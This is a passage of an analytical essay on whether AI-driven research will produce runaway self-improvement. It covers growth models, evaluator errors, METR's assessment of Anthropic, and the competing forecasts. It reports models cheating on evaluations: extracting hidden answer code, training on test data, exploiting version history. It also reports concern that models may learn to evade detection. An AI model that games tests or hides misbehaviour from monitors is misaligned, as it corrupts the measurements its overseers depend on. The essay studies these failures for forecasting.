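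If regressions force a quarter of all rounds to be undone, useful effort falls by a quarter. With λ at 0.3, this slows progress by about 8% but leaves r unchanged. A constant rate of regression therefore delays an acceleration but does not prevent it.

A growing rate of regression is more serious. Suppose the useful share of effort shrinks in proportion to S^(−w) as software improves. Effort then grows in proportion to S^(1−w), and the condition for acceleration becomes

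r(1 − w) > 1

If r is 1.2, a w of one sixth is enough to stop the acceleration, which means the useful share falls by 11% each time software doubles. Ji and Ding's logs show that the share of helpful changes can fall quickly within one loop, but they don't give a value for w, because a research programme can start new loops when old ones become less productive.

### Errors by the evaluator

Whether a round helps also depends on which changes the evaluator accepts. Suppose a fifth of proposed changes help by 2 points and the rest hurt by 1. A good evaluator accepts 90% of the helpful changes and 10% of the harmful ones. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts 18 that help and 8 that hurt, for a net gain of 28 points, or about 1.1 per accepted change.

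| Helpful proposals per 100 | Share of harmful changes accepted | Changes accepted | Net gain | Average per accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 26 | +28 | +1.08 |
| 20 | 50% | 58 | −4 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 10% | 14 | −0.5 | −0.04 |

The average falls to zero if the evaluator accepts 45% of the harmful changes, and becomes slightly negative if it accepts half. At half, a log that counts every accepted change as an improvement would show 58 improvements instead of 26, so the loop would appear to have sped up even though it had started doing harm on average.

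The last row shows what can happen late in a loop, when good ideas are scarce. The evaluator is as accurate as in the first row, but there are now so many more harmful changes than helpful ones that the few harmful ones it accepts cancel the gains. With these numbers, the loop starts to regress when fewer than about one proposal in 19 helps. A developer who tests an evaluator only at the start could miss this.

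Real evaluators can accept a lot of unsatisfactory work. METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes by recent agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In the example, harmful changes make up 31% of accepted changes with the good evaluator and 69% with the bad one. A harmful share of one half would fall between these and leave an average gain of 0.5. But maintainers can reject a harmless fix, for instance because it is badly written, so accepting a fix they would reject is not equivalent to accepting a harmful change.

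False gains also inflate estimates of r. If software appears to double 1.2 times for each doubling of effort, but a sixth of every apparent gain is false, the true r is 1.0. Gains that are real but narrow cause a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish capabilities that help improve algorithms from broader ones that matter to the economy. AI could keep getting faster at optimising code while its judgement or its ability to learn in new settings improved much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in tasks that are easy to check, which fits the record of self-improvement loops with strong evaluators.

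### Capability trends and cheating

Tadepalli's capability estimate rests on METR's time horizons, so cheating on METR's tasks could distort it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

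| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The choice of rule even affects which model leads, since The Decoder reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

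The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had doubled about every 196 days. At that rate, the scoring rule alone makes a difference equal to around two and a half years of progress. If horizons double every four months, the fast end of the range Tadepalli cites, the difference is 18 months.

Counting an exploit as a success measures the wrong ability, but counting it as a failure can understate what the model could have done without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR believed, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, which favours the low figure over the high one.

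Cheating changes the doubling time only if its effect changes over time. If cheating doubled every model's measured horizon, the doubling time would stay the same. But suppose measured horizons rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years, and cheating doubles only the last figure. The real increase is then from 1 hour to 8, and the doubling time is eight months instead of six. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows a similar pattern for errors in the human completion times, which could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but moved doubling times by less than 10%.

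METR's usual rule already removes detected cheating, so a forecaster should correct only for undetected cheating. The rule can also make progress look too fast when cheating declines. If a model honestly solves tasks on which its predecessor cheated, it will get a longer horizon, even if the predecessor could have solved them honestly too. This may soon matter, since *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR has warned that a fall in visible misbehaviour could instead mean that models have learned to evade detection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

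In Tadepalli's model, the return on capability is roughly proportional to how fast horizons grow. The central estimate is 3.45, so real growth would have to be less than a third of measured growth to bring it below 1. Undetected cheating would therefore have to be very large, and growing, to change the forecast this way. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, so an error of 7% would bring it below 1.

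## How far the recorded failures should change forecasts

Closed loops often stall, but in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the increase to AI. The difference may be that Anthropic's researchers correct the mistakes that a closed loop would keep.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal benchmark scores and its computing and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as its main measure. The table compares the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with the earlier rate, using figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR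 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also tried different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and most fitted the data about equally well. Depending on the assumption, one year now brings as much progress as 13 months to almost three years did before.

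METR judged overall that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised the team. It based this judgement partly on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions, so its judgement deserves considerable weight, but other researchers cannot check it.

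AECI is itself a proxy score. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and METR cautioned that overfitting to benchmarks or an unusually slow earlier period could have inflated the estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar limit in industry-wide data from before April. Progress had accelerated on three measures dominated by mathematics and programming, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected.

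### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. The company redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

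The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in a 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later. This is a plausible account of how the acceleration started, and it is compatible with METR's view of late 2025. We cannot tell from the public scores whether AI assistance has since become the main cause.

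Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains each new model. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling both inputs would double progress, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. If both doubled, AI labour would therefore directly account for 46% of the increase. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half.

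AI still caused the rest indirectly if its help was the reason for buying more compute. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because an acceleration that needed extra chips will be harder to continue than one that needed only better AI.

### Whether people supply the correction

METR's interviews suggest a division of labour between AI and people. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Anthropic describes a similar change in engineering, where people now direct Claude and review the code it writes. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs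 of life" that such contributions might come soon.

This fits the experiments on closed loops. Lim and colleagues' agents, for example, rarely changed strategy unless a person insisted. Chen and colleagues found that people still audit the results in nearly all the work they surveyed. They say that replacing unaided self-criticism with checked revision made systems less autonomous but more reliable.

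None of this isolates the effect of human correction. Anthropic also has better models and far more compute than the researchers behind most published loops, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. An outside signal can also replace some human correction, as the competition leaderboard did for A-Evolve-Training.

AI can also help only so much while people do all the correcting. Suppose choosing experiments and checking results took a fifth of researchers' time before AI, and AI cannot speed up this part. Even if everything else became instantaneous, researchers could work only five times as fast. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. If they were right, the work that AI cannot speed up took no more than 8% of their time before AI.

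METR gave the polls little weight, and the true figure may be much lower. But a little human correction can be enough. One instruction changed the strategy of Lim and colleagues' agents, and Shafayat and colleagues used a few labelled problems to decide when to stop training. People may therefore be essential to the current process while doing only a small part of the work, and a model that learned to do that part could remove the limit quickly.

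### What a stall says about runaway improvement

The recorded failures should change a forecast only if they would be less likely in a world where runaway improvement is coming. Here, runaway improvement means that each advance in AI makes the next one come sooner, for long enough to fit many years of progress into one. If p is the probability of runaway improvement before an observation, the probability afterwards is

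p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

where a is the chance of the observation if runaway improvement is coming, and b is the chance if it is not. The numbers below are illustrative, with p at 30%.

| Observation | a | b | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop with a small open model stalls | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29% |
| A large, well-funded loop at a leading company stalls | 0.30 | 0.80 | 14% |
| A leading company doubles its pace, mostly because of AI | 0.60 | 0.30 | 46% |

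A small model would probably stall whether or not runaway improvement were near, so its stall is weak evidence about larger models. Lin's training runs, which used models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, are evidence of this kind. A stall at a leading company would be more surprising if runaway improvement were near, especially if the company had tried several methods and extra compute had not helped.

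Many weak observations can add up, but only if they are independent. Twenty independent stalls in small models would lower the probability from 30% to 13%, slightly more than one stall at a leading company would. The published stalls are far from independent, because many involve small Qwen models trained in similar ways and may share a cause that does not apply to other systems.

The third row depends on its assumptions as much as the others do. If a one-time change in training methods could easily have produced the same acceleration, b might be 0.5, and the probability would rise only to 34%.

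### What the record leaves out

Outsiders see only what leading companies publish, and almost none of it concerns large closed loops. In the illustration, if every stall at a leading company became public, hearing of no stalls would raise the probability of runaway improvement from 30% to 60%. If only one stall in twenty became public, it would raise the probability to 30.5%. Because companies keep so much secret, a lack of reported stalls is almost no evidence that they are succeeding.

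Academic publication distorts the record in both directions. Researchers may abandon a loop that never works and write about one that does, which makes loops look more reliable than they are. But they may also write about an unexpected collapse because it is interesting, which makes failure look more common than it is. The published research is therefore better evidence of how loops can fail than of how often they fail.

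Faults also stay in the record after someone fixes them. Sakana AI acknowledged the flaw in its kernel evaluation within days, and Poolside removed the version history that its agent had exploited. A forecaster who treats these faults as permanent limits would be too pessimistic. Yet each repair depended on somebody noticing a suspicious result, and a loop running ten times as fast would leave less time to notice one.

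Old results can mislead even when the original measurement was sound. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025. It began a new study that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most from AI stay away, the study will underestimate how much AI helps. The earlier slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and the new study could not provide a reliable replacement.

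Selection also affects the favorable evidence. METR studied a company that had recently moved ahead of its competitors, and a leading company is more likely than average to have had an unusually good year. This may partly explain why the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers.

### Failures that newer models have reduced

Failures that come from a lack of skill have declined quickly. GPT-3.5 made the STOP improver worse, but GPT-4 made it better. Agents that test and revise their instructions now outperform human-written ones on some tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. When Anthropic asked successive models to make training code run faster, the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Mythos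 Preview less than a year later.

A faulty evaluator may remain faulty even as the model becomes more capable. A majority vote still rewards a mistake that most answers share, and a better agent may find leaked solutions sooner. The Go program KataGo kept its blind spot despite its superhuman strength and three attempts to fix it.

The newest models reportedly cheat less on complex tasks, but several recent Claude models still trained on test data in Lim and colleagues' preliminary runs. The best agents of late 2026 also still showed poor research judgement on RSI Bench, where they stopped early and tested the wrong ideas, although their scores were rising fast.

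Forecasts should give little weight to old stalls caused by weak proposals and more to those caused by uninformative evaluators. Stalls of the second kind may still end if developers can find a better external signal. The hardest cases are tasks such as choosing a research direction, for which nobody has a quick and trustworthy test.

### The case for compounding acceleration

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms supplied a share s of earlier progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

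1 + 1/s

to double the total. *My picture of the present in AI* puts s at perhaps 60% to 80%, which gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments does not speed up, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, close to the figure of 12 in the Slack polls.

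Researchers who are ten times as fast can build better AI, which speeds them up further. Cotra argues that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar view and adds that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz also argues that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at the release of Mythos, but that the unreleased models show continued faster growth.

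The data also allow an intermediate interpretation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. On this fit, forecasters would still extrapolate a substantial acceleration, but a smaller one.

Cotra's calculation also implies that, with s at 60%, doubling the overall pace of progress takes about 7 times as much labour and quadrupling it takes 36 times as much, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. AI would therefore have to make researchers another five times as fast to double the pace again. That may be possible, since METR found that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down as recently as early 2025, but AI's help would have to keep growing very quickly.

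The estimate of labour also falls if research compute has increased. Suppose algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. In Tadepalli's model, labour would have to increase by a factor of 5.3 to achieve this if research compute stayed the same, but only by a factor of 3 if research compute doubled.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than Davidson had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A doubling driven by extra labour counts against the view that scarce compute makes such labour nearly useless, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. This is the most convincing reading of METR's results, because they show that AI can already contribute a great deal, but one year of faster growth is little evidence about whether the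 growth rate will keep rising.

### Friction and diminishing returns

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI to become central to its own development without causing a runaway acceleration. Lambert says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, larger improvements from each model than from the last, and no loss of efficiency over time. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, partly because adding agents and compute to a problem also adds repetition and waste.

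Lambert's best argument is that the agents in Karpathy's autoresearch loop work to lower a single number, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, including some that are hard to define. According to Lambert, over 90% of the challenge in good post-training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks. This fits the published loops, which often improved what they measured but made something else worse.

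METR's results weaken Lambert's prediction that progress will look more linear than exponential, but do not refute it. Anthropic's scores could follow one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one afterwards. Lambert also wrote in March, before the assessment, and already expected a year or more of rapid progress. The growth models provide a stronger objection, because in them a constant rate of waste delays an acceleration but does not prevent it. The friction Lambert describes would have to take a growing share of the effort to prevent one.

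Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Each step forward is getting harder, and maintaining the pace already takes exponentially more resources, so AI's help may go mostly towards preventing a slowdown.

The size of this shortfall is uncertain. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, research effort rises 9% per index point and would need to rise 15%, so the feedback would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings have made that claim harder to defend, but they don't overturn the argument about diminishing returns, because feedback too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace for a while.

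### What "self" means in self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. At Anthropic, the system that improves includes researchers, chips and benchmarks as well as Claude, so faster progress at the company does not show that Claude could keep improving without the rest. Salvaggio adds that reinforcement learning has mainly improved performance on tasks with checkable answers, and that copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas because they share their training.

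Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design and run their own studies, which the human researchers then graded. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research, largely because they did not respond to feedback or abandon approaches that were clearly not working.

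This is good evidence that the agents tested could not replace the researchers, and it supports the explanation that people supply the missing correction. It is weaker evidence about later models. A closed loop can also take in varied information by running its own experiments and reading new results. A forecast of how fast AI will progress depends less on whether "self" is the right word than on how much of the work still has to wait for people.

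### Observations that would separate the views

Evidence from the next few years could settle much of this disagreement. The thresholds below are rough, and each applies only if its measure is still a good proxy and no test has leaked.

| Observation | Would support compounding | Would support friction |
|---|---|---|
| AECI growth over the next year, with training compute on its old trend | More than 40 points | Fewer than 20 points |
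| Gain from a month-long closed research campaign, compared with a supervised one on the same budget | At least 80% as large | Less than half as large |
| Gains made by three successive AI models, each improving the same starting system on the same budget | Each at least 20% larger than the last | No increase after the first |
| Speed of researchers with the latest AI, compared with no AI | At least 4 times as fast | Less than twice as fast |
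| Pace of progress when research compute grows no faster than before 2025 | At least 1.7 times the old pace | Less than 1.3 times the old pace |
| Acceleration on new tasks that are hard to check automatically | At least 1.5 times the old rate | Less than 1.1 times the old rate |

AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. Another year at 29 would fit a single change to a faster but steady pace. It would count against both a rapid return to the old trend and forecasts of the fastest compounding.

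Comparing closed and supervised campaigns would be the most direct way to test whether people supply the missing correction. Both teams would need the same starting point and a hidden final test. Five or more campaigns on different problems would reduce the influence of luck and show whether the closed loop fails only when the first plan is poor.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a true fourfold speedup as a reason to expect full automation much sooner. The speedup would count as fourfold only if AI were as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. A controlled study could give one group the latest AI and the other a model from a year earlier. This would avoid some of the problems that Becker and colleagues met, since few researchers would now agree to work without AI. It would measure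 only the latest year's gain, so estimating the whole speedup would take several such studies.

Other companies' results would test nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic was only catching up on reasoning training. If it was, OpenAI should not show a second lasting acceleration without another change in method. If OpenAI's scores, including those of its unreleased models, rise at 1.5 times their 2025 rate for a year while its compute grows as before, AI assistance becomes the likelier cause of the acceleration at both companies.
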